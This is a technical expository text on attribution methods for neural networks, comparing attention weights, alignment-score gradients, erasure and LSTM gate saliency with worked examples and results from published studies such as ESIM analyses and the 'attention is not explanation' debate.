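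Arora and colleagues recognise this weakness and add a second measure, compactness. It counts how often the selected parts still prefer the right answer, and it gives small selections more weight. The averages below are for whole attention heads and layer blocks:

| Method | Share of preference kept | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation difference | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Exact replacement, one part at a time | 1.15 | 0.41 |
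| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

A random order scores about 0.25 on the first measure, so gradient × activation difference is only a little better than chance on it. Averaging the gradient over 10 steps gives much better results, which also beat those of exact replacement. Matryoshka attribution is clearly ahead on the first measure but barely ahead on compactness. When Arora and colleagues scored individual hidden units instead of whole blocks, integrated gradients were more compact than the standard version of their method on seven of eight tasks and tied on the eighth.

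## Scoring attention weights

Attention weights look like importance scores because every position has one, none is negative, and they add up to 1. In 2018, Ghaeini and colleagues examined the attention of a network that compares two sentences and found that it hardly changed when the network's decision changed.

### How ESIM compares two sentences

The network was ESIM, the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model, which Chen, Ling and colleagues (2016) presented in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*. It reached 88.0% accuracy on SNLI.

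A bidirectional LSTM reads the premise and the hypothesis separately and produces a hidden state $a_i$ for each premise word and $b_j$ for each hypothesis word. The alignment score of two words is the dot product of their hidden states, $e_{ij} = a_i \cdot b_j$. Two softmaxes then work on the same table of alignment scores, one along its rows and one down its columns:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad \tilde{a}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, b_j$$

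$$\beta_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{kj})}, \qquad \tilde{b}_j = \sum_i \beta_{ij}\, a_i$$

For "kid" in the premise, $\tilde{a}_i$ is an average of the hypothesis's hidden states, weighted towards those that match "kid". ESIM joins $a_i$, $\tilde{a}_i$, their difference and their entry-by-entry product into one vector, and does the same for each hypothesis word. Chen and colleagues expected the difference and the product to help with relations such as contradiction.

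A layer shortens these vectors, and a second bidirectional LSTM then processes each sentence's vectors in order. ESIM takes the average and the maximum of each hidden unit over all the words, and a small classifier turns the results into scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction.

Ghaeini and colleagues trained two versions of ESIM, ESIM-50 and ESIM-300, named after their number of dimensions. They gave ESIM-50 the premise "A kid is playing in the garden" with three hypotheses, that the kid is taking a nap, having fun with her family, or just having fun. ESIM-50 correctly chose contradiction, neutral and entailment, respectively, even though the three attention maps looked much alike.

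This is not very surprising, because the three hypotheses share most of their words, and "garden" matches "garden" whatever the label is. An attention map is also not specific to a class, so the same map would have to explain both why the network chose "neutral" and why it rejected "entailment".

### Taking the gradient of an alignment

To find out how the alignment affected the decision, Ghaeini and colleagues treated each alignment score as a variable and scored it by

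$$\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial e_{ij}}\right|$$

where $S$ is the class score of the label that the network chose. These maps did differ. For the nap, the largest values were on "is playing" with "taking a nap", and on the phrase about the garden. For the family, they were on "kid" with "her family", and for the plain entailment on "kid is playing" with "is having fun".

The other case study compared ESIM-50 and ESIM-300. The hypothesis was "A man ordered a book", and the premise was either "John ordered a book from amazon" or the same sentence with "Mary" in place of "John". ESIM-50 did not link the names to "man" and predicted "neutral" both times. ESIM-300 correctly predicted "entailment" for John and "contradiction" for Mary.

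Again the attention maps looked similar, even for the pairs "John" and "man" and "Mary" and "man", but the gradients differed. ESIM-50 had its largest gradients on the alignment of "ordered", while ESIM-300 had larger ones on the alignment of each name with "man". Ghaeini and colleagues concluded that the two networks computed similar alignments but used them differently.

That is a reasonable guess, but the two networks' maps for the John sentence show gradients of different class scores, "neutral" in one and "entailment" in the other. Some of the difference between the maps may therefore come from the class and not from the network. Computing the gradients of all three class scores in both networks would separate the two effects.

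The absolute value also removes the sign, so we can't tell from the map whether a stronger match between "kid" and "her family" would have made "neutral" more or less likely.

Ghaeini and colleagues selected these examples. An appendix adds five sentence pairs about counting and dates, but the paper has no quantitative test of the scores. The gradient maps differ between decisions, which counts in their favour, but random maps would differ too.

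Setting $e_{ij}$ to a very large negative number removes that pair of words from both softmaxes, so any change in the class score is direct evidence that the pair mattered. The premise has seven words and the nap hypothesis nine, so checking all 63 pairs takes 64 forward passes, including one with no pair removed.

### What the softmax does to the gradient

The alignment score affects the class score $S$ only through a softmax, which changes what its gradient measures. Suppose a single softmax produces the weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$, and let $g_j = \partial S/\partial \alpha_j$. If a linear classifier is applied directly to the weighted average of the hidden states, then $S = w \cdot \sum_j \alpha_j h_j + b$, so $g_j = w \cdot h_j$. This is what hidden state $j$ would add to the class score if its weight were 1.

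Raising one alignment score raises its own weight and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial e_j} = \alpha_j(1-\alpha_j), \qquad \frac{\partial \alpha_k}{\partial e_j} = -\alpha_k\alpha_j \quad (k \neq j)$$

The chain rule adds up the effects through all the weights:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial e_j} = \alpha_j g_j - \alpha_j \sum_k \alpha_k g_k = \alpha_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k \alpha_k g_k\Big)$$

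*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives the same expression for the training loss. The bracketed term compares position $j$ with the weighted average over all positions, so a position gets a large score only if it has some weight and differs from that average.

Suppose the weights are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and $g$ is (2, 1, 0). The weighted average of $g$ is 1.97, so the alignment-score gradients are

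- 0.98 × (2 − 1.97) = 0.029
- 0.01 × (1 − 1.97) = −0.010
- 0.01 × (0 − 1.97) = −0.020

If the class score is $S = 2\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$, the position with weight 0.98 contributes 1.96 of the total 1.97. The gradient with respect to its pre-softmax score is still tiny, because the weight can hardly rise further. This is another case of saturation, here in the softmax. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) discusses the same flat regions as an obstacle to training.

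With the same $g$ and the more even weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the top position supplies less of the class score (1.2 out of 1.4), but its alignment-score gradient is 0.36, twelve times as large. A map of $|\partial S/\partial e_{ij}|$ can therefore make a word pair look unimportant when its attention weight is near 1 and crucial when the weight is intermediate.

The gradients with respect to the alignment scores in one softmax always add up to zero, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the weights. Here the −0.010 and −0.020 offset the 0.029, apart from rounding. If we take absolute values, the two positions with almost no weight together look as important as the one with almost all of it.

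A gradient can also vanish without saturation. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the alignment-score gradient is close to zero when the competing positions have similar values of $g$, even if those values are large. The paper calls this "attention self-repair". For example, with weights of (0.5, 0.5) and $g$ = (2, 2), both gradients are exactly zero.

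Moving attention from one position to the other makes no difference, so zero is the right score for that change. But the network may have relied completely on the information that both positions hold, and the zeros would not show this.

### Erasing a weight

Erasure avoids the flat slope and can be done in two ways. The first sets a weight to zero and leaves the others unchanged. In the example, this lowers $S$ from 1.97 to 0.01, a drop of 1.96. The second also rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1 again. The weights become (0, 0.5, 0.5) and $S$ falls to 0.5, a drop of 1.47.

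Recent work on saving memory in language models gives the exact effect of erasure with rescaling. If $o$ is the averaged vector and $v_j$ the vector at position $j$, then *PeekKV* (2026) shows that removing the position changes the average by

$$\Delta o = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(o - v_j)$$

*CAOTE* (2025) uses the same result to decide which tokens a model can drop from its memory. It shows that removing the token with the lowest attention weight may not change the output least, because the change also depends on the vectors.

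When $S$ is linear in the averaged vector, the formula gives a drop in the class score of

$$\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\Big(g_j - \sum_k \alpha_k g_k\Big) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha_j}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial e_j}$$

For the top position this is 0.0294/0.02 = 1.47, the same as before. Dividing the alignment-score gradient by $1-\alpha_j$ thus undoes the saturation without another forward pass. In a network with more layers after the attention, $S$ isn't linear, so the result is only an estimate.

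| Score | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient with respect to the weight | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient with respect to the alignment score | 0.029 | −0.010 | −0.020 |
| Drop in $S$ on erasure, no rescaling | 1.96 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Drop in $S$ on erasure, with rescaling | 1.47 | −0.010 | −0.020 |

The score for position 2 changes sign between the last two rows. Erasing the position without rescaling removes its small contribution, so $S$ falls. Rescaling also moves its weight to the other positions, nearly all of it to position 1, so $S$ rises.

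Rescaling is usually the better choice. The network never produces weights that add up to less than 1, so removing a weight without rescaling the others gives the later layers an input unlike any they saw in training. The drop without rescaling, which equals weight × gradient for a linear $S$, also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Suppose we shift all the hidden states so that every $g_j$ goes up by 3, and lower the classifier's constant by 3. The class score stays the same for any weights that add up to 1, and so do the alignment-score gradients and the drops with rescaling. But weight × gradient changes from (1.96, 0.01, 0) to (4.90, 0.04, 0.03).

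ESIM has a further complication, because each alignment score feeds two softmaxes. Writing $g_{ij}$ for the gradient with respect to $\alpha_{ij}$ and $q_{ij}$ for the gradient with respect to $\beta_{ij}$, we get

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial e_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\Big(g_{ij} - \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, g_{ik}\Big) + \beta_{ij}\Big(q_{ij} - \sum_k \beta_{kj}\, q_{kj}\Big)$$

If one term were 0.03 and the other −0.03, the map would show nothing for a pair of words that mattered on both sides. One backward pass supplies everything needed for both terms, so reporting them separately takes little extra work.

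The hidden states $a_i$ and $b_j$ also go directly into the long vectors that the second LSTM reads, so a word may still have affected the decision through its hidden state even if all its alignments have low scores.

### Whether attention weights explain decisions

In 2019 a dispute broke out over raw attention weights, which many papers had plotted as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if the weights explain a decision, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the output. They tested this on text classification, question answering and SNLI, mostly with a bidirectional LSTM and one attention layer on top. Their SNLI network applied attention only to the premise, and they did not test networks with attention in both directions, such as ESIM.

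To measure agreement they used Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that the scores agree on 70% of the pairs. The gradient score was in effect the absolute value of gradient × input, with the attention weights held fixed. The ranges below cover the different classes:

| Data | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and gradient, no LSTM | Attention and erasure, LSTM |
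|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

The "no LSTM" network processes each word on its own before the attention layer. Agreement was much higher in this network, which suggests that the mixing of words in the hidden states causes much of the disagreement in other networks.

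Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, so the order of the many unimportant words can hide agreement on the few that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but replied that the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and erasure, which was higher by about 0.2 on average. SNLI was the one exception, so this defence is weak for sentence pairs.

In other experiments, "Attention is not Explanation" kept the hidden states and changed only the weights. It shuffled the weights at random 100 times for each text, and the output often barely changed, even when one word had held most of the weight. It also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output probability by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, it found weights that were almost as different as two sets of weights can be.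 In one negative film review, the original weights favoured "waste" and the substitutes favoured "was", but the output was the same.

Shuffling the weights did change the output considerably in some cases, such as when a network recognised diabetes in a hospital discharge summary. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few indicative words determine the output in the diabetes cases.

Measuring the change in probabilities makes the weights look less important than they are. If the score of "negative" exceeds that of "positive" by 6, and new weights reduce the lead to 5, the probability of "negative" only falls from 0.998 to 0.993, although the lead has shrunk by a sixth. The experiment still shows that many of these decisions would have been the same with very different attention weights, but it doesn't show that the weights had no effect on the class scores.

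### Which weights have to go before the label changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, and ignored how the hidden states relate to words. Their networks sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings of film, restaurant and product reviews. They erased weights, rescaled the rest and recorded how the output changed.

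Erasing the largest weight usually had more effect than erasing a random one, as expected. But in networks that attend to whole sentences, for 84% to 90% of the documents, neither erasure changed the label, even though most documents had ten sentences or fewer. The evidence may have been spread over several sentences, in which case we learn little from removing one.

They therefore erased weights one after another until the label changed, in four orders: random, by attention weight, by the gradient with respect to each weight, and by the product of weight and gradient. A good ranking should need few erasures. The attention weights generally needed fewer than random order but often many more than the gradients. In 10 of the 16 networks with a recurrent or convolutional layer before the attention, the gradient needed fewer erasures than attention for over half of the test documents. In all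 16, the gradient needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

This comparison favours the gradient somewhat, because the gradient has a sign. A position may have a large attention weight because it holds strong evidence against the chosen label, and erasing it makes that label less likely to change. The gradient ranking puts such positions last, while the attention ranking may put them first. So the result is good evidence that attention weights don't identify what supports a label, but weaker evidence that they fail to identify what the network used. Serrano and Smith note that they did not test this broader sense of importance.

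The results also depended on the layer before the attention. With a recurrent layer, Serrano and Smith often had to erase a large share of the attention weights before the label changed. The label changed after fewer erasures with a convolutional layer, which mixes each word only with its close neighbours, and after fewer still with neither layer. In that last case, the attention weights ranked the positions about as well as the gradient or better.

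### The reply, and what it leaves standing

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding of weak correlations but not the argument from substitute weights. They argued that the network computes its weights from the hidden states, and that nobody had shown a network that would produce the substitutes. An average film review has 179 weights, and choosing them freely allows so many combinations that finding substitutes proves little. They added that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

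They also tested whether the networks needed attention by fixing all the weights at the same value. On two sets of news texts, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell by less than 0.01. They dropped those datasets because attention that doesn't improve a network's predictions can't be expected to explain them.

Next they trained rival networks to match the original's outputs while making their attention as different from the original's as possible. This worked, although the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's searches. On IMDb, for example, one rival matched the original's F1 score of about 0.90, while its attention differed from the original's by more than half the maximum possible amount.

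Finally, they tested whether the weights were useful elsewhere. They replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processes every word separately, and made it average the words with weights taken from another network. The cells show F1 scores:

| Data | LSTM, own weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, rival's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
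| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentiment Treebank | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's own weights helped the simple network on every task, and the rival's weights hurt it on the two sentiment tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that ordinary attention captures something real about which words matter. It evidently does, but the weights could highlight words that are informative for the task in general while the LSTM based its decision on hidden states in which all the words are mixed. And since the LSTM computes the weights from the whole text, they can give the simple network some information about the LSTM's decision.

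The rival networks don't settle the matter either, because two networks can reach the same label in different ways, and each one's attention might faithfully reflect how it did so. For explaining a particular decision, the more relevant experiment is still to change the attention weights inside the trained network and observe the output. That experiment still supports Jain and Wallace's finding that the weights often make little difference in single-text classifiers with an LSTM.

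### Why shuffled weights change so little

In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar et al. (2020) traced this to the hidden states. When the hidden states are nearly the same at all positions, the values of $g_j$ are too, so moving attention from one position to another hardly changes the class score.

The similarity of the hidden states is the average cosine between each one and the mean of them all, which is 1 when all point the same way. Across 14 datasets, the LSTMs scored between 0.43 and 0.77, with 0.56 on SNLI. Vectors in random directions scored between 0.02 and 0.30.

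A high cosine does not guarantee that the weights are irrelevant, though. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) each have a cosine of 0.995 with their mean, but a classifier that reads only the second number would give opposite answers for the two, and shifting attention between them could flip the label. The effect of the weights depends on how much the hidden states differ in the direction that the classifier reads. Mohankumar and colleagues confirmed that shuffling the weights had little effect on several of the datasets, which is better evidence of irrelevance than a high cosine.

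To fix this, they penalised similar hidden states during training. The cosine dropped to between 0.04 and 0.24, and accuracy usually changed by one or two points, though on questions about CNN news articles it fell from 63.1% to 58.2%. Shuffling the weights now changed the output more, and erasing the top-ranked positions changed the label sooner. Punctuation made up 11% of the tokens in Yelp reviews, and its share of the attention fell from 28.6% to 3.1%.

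The correlation between attention and gradients rose on every dataset except SNLI, where it fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.51. Sentence pairs may need a different treatment from single texts. Like the changed LSTM that Ismail and colleagues proposed for fading gradients, the treated model is a new network, and its attention can't explain what the old one did.

### Scoring the input words instead

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. Most of the papers in the dispute were meant to help a model's developer find the input words that a prediction depended on. Gradient and erasure methods address that goal directly, and they account for the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output. Attention weights describe only one step of it, where each position may already hold information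 from other words. They take less computation to obtain, but a gradient needs only one more backward pass.

This argument is hard to rebut when the question is about input words, but it doesn't cover the question that Ghaeini and colleagues asked. Input saliency scores "Mary" and "man" separately, and neither score shows whether the network compared the two. A score for the alignment at least concerns the comparison. Bastings and Filippova themselves call the role of attention a perfectly good subject of research.

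They also cite a warning from Shikhar Vashishth and colleagues (2019) that results from single-text classifiers may not hold where a network has to relate two texts to each other, as in language inference. Random attention weights hardly hurt a text classifier's performance, but equal weights substantially hurt a translation system's.

The little evidence on sentence pairs concerns plausibility. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) used a version of SNLI in which people had highlighted the words that justify each label. Its network compares each word's hidden state with the final hidden state of the other sentence. It has no word-to-word table like ESIM's, so the results may not carry over.

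For entailment pairs, a simple alternative to attention weights scores a word by how similar its embedding is to the embeddings in the other sentence, leaving out function words. With the cut-off for an important word at 0.7, human highlights matched this alternative with a score of 0.65 and attention weights with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Much of the attention fell on articles and punctuation.

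The network may still have used those positions. After an LSTM, the hidden state at a full stop can hold a summary of the sentence, so an implausible attention map may be faithful. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that SNLI has accidental clues, such as words about animals and the outdoors that occur more often in entailment pairs. If a network relied on these clues, a faithful attention map would look odd to people.

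In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether showing users attention weights increases their trust and reliance. They used only tasks where the weights correlate well with gradient-based importance, and concluded that attention fails as an explanation even on these tasks. But trust is different from faithfulness, and a misleading explanation might increase trust.

### Multiplying attention by its gradient

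Transformers contain many attention layers, and several methods for them combine each weight with its gradient. Grad-SAM did so in 2021. A recent version for language models is Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, introduced. For each layer it scores position $i$ by

$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\; \lambda_i \sum_c \frac{\partial l}{\partial o_c}\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

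Here $l$ is the score of the next token, $\lambda_i$ the weight of the position, $v_{ic}$ entry $c$ of its vector, and $o_c$ entry $c$ of the averaged vector. The method then combines the layers. Since $o = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i$, the sum over $c$ is the gradient with respect to the weight. With true attention weights, $H_i$ would be the weight times the gradient, with negative values set to zero.

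Weight × gradient ranks a position by its share of the score, which can differ from the effect of removing it. With weights of (0.7, 0.3) and gradient $g$ = (1, 2), the score $S$ is 1.3. The products are 0.7 and 0.6, so the first position ranks higher, but erasing it and rescaling the remaining weight to 1 raises $S$ to 2. Setting negative values to zero also removes all evidence against the chosen token from the map.

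Grad-ELLM differs from the plain product only in replacing the softmax weights with the alignment scores, rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Alignment scores of 4, 3 and 0 give softmax weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, but rescaled values of 1, 0.75 and 0. This spreads the scores over more words. However, the rescaled values are not the weights the model used, so the result is not a true weight × gradient.

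Huang and Chan compared the method with raw attention, gradients, erasure and random scores on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They blanked out words at random, with probabilities that depended on each method's scores, and measured how much each model's output changed. They adjusted the scores beforehand so that every method blanked out the same expected share of words, because otherwise a method could do better simply by keeping more of the text.

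Removing high-scoring words had the largest average effect on both models when Grad-ELLM assigned the scores. Grad-ELLM led the next best method by 0.919 to 0.887 on the first model and by 0.520 to 0.517 on the second, where random scores reached 0.499. Its lead on the first model comes entirely from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Averaged over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM gets 0.550 on that model and raw attention gets 0.567.

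When the high-scoring words were kept instead, no method was clearly best, and Grad-ELLM did slightly worse than raw attention on both models. Most methods, including Grad-ELLM, beat random scores only when the expected share of words kept or removed was above one half.

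## Scoring the gates of an LSTM

In their study of ESIM, Ghaeini and colleagues scored the LSTM gates as well as the alignments. They say researchers rarely analyse gates, possibly because gates are high-dimensional and complex. ESIM-50 has one bidirectional LSTM layer before the attention step and one after it. Each direction of each layer has three gates with 50 entries each, so every word has 600 gate values.

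They took the derivative of the chosen label's score with respect to each entry of a gate, then took the norm of these derivatives. This gives one number per gate and word, such as $\|\partial S/\partial f_t\|$ for the forget gate at word $t$. They plotted this number next to the norm of the gate itself, $\|f_t\|$ in this example, for the input, forget and output gates of both layers.

### What the gate curves showed

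The examples were again the three hypotheses about the kid in the garden. For the neutral one, "A kid is having fun in the garden with her family", most of the gate saliency fell on "with her family", where the gates' values were also high. Ghaeini and colleagues attributed the label to this focus on information missing from the premise.

The entailment hypothesis is the same sentence without "with her family", so the examples already contain an erasure test. Deleting those words changed ESIM-50's label from neutral to entailment, which confirms that they mattered. The test can't isolate the effect of the gates, because deleting the words also removes everything they would have added to the memory.

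For the contradiction, "A kid is taking a nap in the garden", saliency in the first layer was high at "taking" and "in". In the second layer it was mainly at "nap", the word that contradicts "playing". Ghaeini and colleagues found that saliency was generally more concentrated in the second layer, and thought this made sense because attention comes between the two layers. But the vector at "nap" in the second layer already includes the comparison with the premise, so a peak there may come more from the comparison than from the gates. In the LSTMs that read from right to left, saliency sometimes peaked at other words.

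These findings come from three sentence pairs with the same premise, all run through one network. Ghaeini and colleagues didn't change any gate to see whether the label depended on it. They also normalised the curves, so readers can compare where the curves peak but not how large the scores are.

### A gate's score depends on its content

Each gate multiplies its content, and the derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor. The chain rule therefore gives

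$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial f_t} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial c_t} \odot c_{t-1}, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial i_t} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial c_t} \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_t} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_t} \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The derivatives with respect to $c_t$ and $h_t$ are total derivatives, which include the effects on later words.

For example, one entry of these vectors might have an old memory of 2, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and a candidate of −1. The new memory is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.3. Its derivative with respect to the forget gate is the old memory, 2, and its derivative with respect to the input gate is the candidate, −1. The derivative for the forget gate would still be 2 if that gate were at 0.1. A high gate saliency therefore means that the gate multiplied a large value and that the class score was sensitive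 to the result, whether or not the gate was open.

An LSTM usually starts with an empty memory, so the forget gate's saliency at the first word is exactly zero, whatever the word is. The memory can then grow well beyond 1 as the sentence goes on, while tanh keeps the contents of the other two gates between −1 and 1. A forget-gate curve may therefore rise towards the end of a sentence, where "with her family" appears, just because the memory has grown. That growth can't explain the input gate's curve, but it is a reason to plot the size of the content as well.

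Ghaeini and colleagues also observed that the saliency curves of the three gates tended to agree within a layer, and suggested reading them together. Part of this agreement follows from the algebra. The input and forget gates share the factor $\partial S/\partial c_t$, which is itself

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial c_t} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_t} \odot o_t \odot (1-\tanh^2 c_t) + \frac{\partial S}{\partial c_{t+1}} \odot f_{t+1}$$

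The output gate's factor, $\partial S/\partial h_t$, appears in the first term. Suppose $\partial S/\partial c_t$ is 1 at "nap" and 0.1 at "the", and that both words have an old memory of 1.5 and a candidate of 0.8. The forget gate then scores 1.5 and 0.15, and the input gate 0.8 and 0.08. Both curves peak at "nap", although the gates and their contents are the same for both words. Agreement among the three gates' curves is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements. Plotting the norm of $\partial S/\partial c_t$ alongside the curves would show how much of each peak comes from the shared factor.

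### Combining the entries of a gate

The norm removes the sign, so it can't show whether opening a gate further would raise or lower the chosen label's score. It can also rank words differently from a signed score. Suppose a gate has two entries, both at 0.8, and their derivatives are (0.5, −0.5) at one word and (0.3, 0.3) at another. The norms are 0.71 and 0.42, so the first word ranks higher. But opening both entries by the same small amount has no net effect on the label's score at the first word and raises it at the second.

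A signed sum is easier to defend for gates than for embeddings, where flipping the sign of a dimension throughout the network can change the sum. If we flip the sign of a memory entry in the same way, its content and $\partial S/\partial c_t$ both change sign, so the gate's derivative stays the same.

One natural signed score comes from multiplying the whole gate by a number $m$, which is normally 1, and taking the derivative with respect to $m$:

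$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial m}\bigg|_{m=1} = \sum_k f_{t,k}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial f_{t,k}}$$

For the two words above, this gives 0 and 0.48. The 0 comes from two strong effects that cancel, so the norm is worth reporting too.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used such a multiplier on the attention heads of transformers. As with gates, the derivative with respect to the multiplier equals the dot product of the head's output and the gradient with respect to that output. The score therefore depends on the head's output. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) points out that two heads with very different attention patterns can get similar scores if their outputs are comparable.

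Michel and colleagues averaged the absolute value of content × gradient for each attention head over many examples and removed the lowest-scoring heads first. They could remove up to 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% in BERT without a noticeable loss. Removing heads in this order also gave better results than ordering them by the measured effect of removing each one alone. These results are good evidence that content × gradient can find dispensable parts, but they concern whole attention heads and averages over a dataset, so they don't show that the score works for one gate at one word.

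They found the absolute value crucial because positive and negative scores would otherwise cancel when averaged across examples. A score for a single decision can keep its sign because it isn't averaged. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) uses both signed and absolute scores for attention heads. A negative derivative of the loss marks a head that supports the correct token, and a positive one marks a head that may be harmful. The heatmap shows the absolute values.

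### Before or after the sigmoid

Differentiating with respect to the number that enters the sigmoid, instead of the gate value that comes out, gives a different score. If $a$ is that number and $f = \sigma(a)$, then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial f}\, f(1-f)$$

The backward equations in Greff and colleagues include this factor because training has to carry the gradient through the sigmoid to the weights. In the worked step, the derivative of the memory with respect to the forget gate falls from 2 to 2 × 0.09 = 0.18, while the derivative for the input gate goes from −1 to −1 × 0.25 = −0.25. Taking the derivatives before the sigmoid instead of after it therefore moves the forget gate from first to second place.

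Saturation also affects gates. When a gate is at 0.99, the derivative with respect to the sigmoid's input is only about 1% of the derivative with respect to its output, however much memory the gate lets through. The derivative with respect to the output avoids this problem and is better for measuring how the gate affected its content. The derivative with respect to the input shows how the class score responds to a small change in that input. Standard LSTM routines usually return only hidden states and cell states, so computing either derivative requires writing out the LSTM step in code.

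A gate's score also isn't a score for the word at that position. The gate depends on the previous hidden state as well as the current word, so the gates at "nap" partly reflect the preceding words, "A kid is taking a". The current word also affects all three gates and the candidate, while the derivative with respect to one gate holds the others fixed.

Suppose a small change $\varepsilon$ in the embedding raises the input gate by $0.1\varepsilon$ and the candidate by $0.2\varepsilon$. In the worked step, their product changes by $0.1\varepsilon \times (-1) + 0.5 \times 0.2\varepsilon = 0$. The word therefore has no net effect through the gate and the candidate, even though both have nonzero derivatives. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020) separates these effects by splitting a word's influence into paths through individual gates.

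### What to replace a gate with

Erasing a gate means replacing its value, and at least three replacements are plausible. The table shows the result of using each one for the forget gate in the worked step, where the new memory was 1.3. We assume that this gate averages 0.85 over many texts.

| New forget gate | New memory | Change | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −1.8 | The old memory that the gate let through |
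| 1 | 1.5 | +0.2 | The old memory that the gate held back |
| 0.85 | 1.2 | −0.1 | How far the gate departed from its average |

Even the sign of the score depends on which of the three values the gate is set to. None of them is clearly neutral, because setting the gate to each one measures a different effect. Setting the gate to 0 has the same effect on the new memory as erasing the old memory, so the resulting score reflects the old memory's content at least as much as the gate.

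"Removing" a gate can mean opposite things. Greff and colleagues removed a gate from the architecture by fixing it at 1, which lets everything pass, whereas erasing a gate by multiplying it by zero lets nothing pass.

The memory is a linear function of the gate, so derivative × difference gives the changes in the table exactly. Errors start at the next operation, the tanh. With an output gate of 0.5, closing the forget gate lowers the hidden state from 0.43 to −0.23, a drop of 0.66. Using the derivative at the original values gives an estimated drop of only 0.23, because tanh is fairly flat at 1.3 and much steeper near zero. For the small change to 0.85, the estimate of −0.013 is close to the true −0.014.

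Tests on recent models show how much the choice can matter. Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi (2026), in *Gated Recurrent Transformers*, built language models that send their internal state through the same few layers several times. After each round, a gate $g$ blends the old state with a proposed new one:

$$h_{\text{new}} = g \odot h_{\text{old}} + (1-g) \odot h_{\text{proposed}}$$

Their largest compact model had a loss of 2.68 with its trained gates. Fixing every gate at 1, which discards each proposal, raised the loss to 5.26. Fixing every gate at 0, which discards the old state, raised it to 12.03. Judged by the increase in loss, the gates look more than three times as important in the second test as in the first.

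With the gates set to 0, the model had a loss of 12.03, which is worse than the 10.8 it would get by giving all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability. The trained gates averaged between about 0.8 and 0.9, so setting them to 0 gives the layers inputs unlike any in training. The loss probably measures that disruption more than what the gates normally contribute.

Similar warnings apply to other parts of a transformer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for a component's output. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), keeping only a selected set of components preserved the prediction in 33% of cases when the rest were replaced with zeros, 5% with averages, and 3% with values from another input. Zero is less arbitrary for a gate, because it means the gate is closed, but the gate's value may never come near zero.

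*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all replacement values on one scale. The part's original value is at +1, its value on a contrasting input is at −1, and the midpoint is at 0. If the forget gate is at 0.9 in one sentence and 0.7 in the contrasting one, the gate's average value of 0.85 is at +0.5, a fully open gate (1) is at +2, and a closed gate (0) is at −8. Closing the gate moves it 4.5 times as far as switching to the contrasting sentence does.

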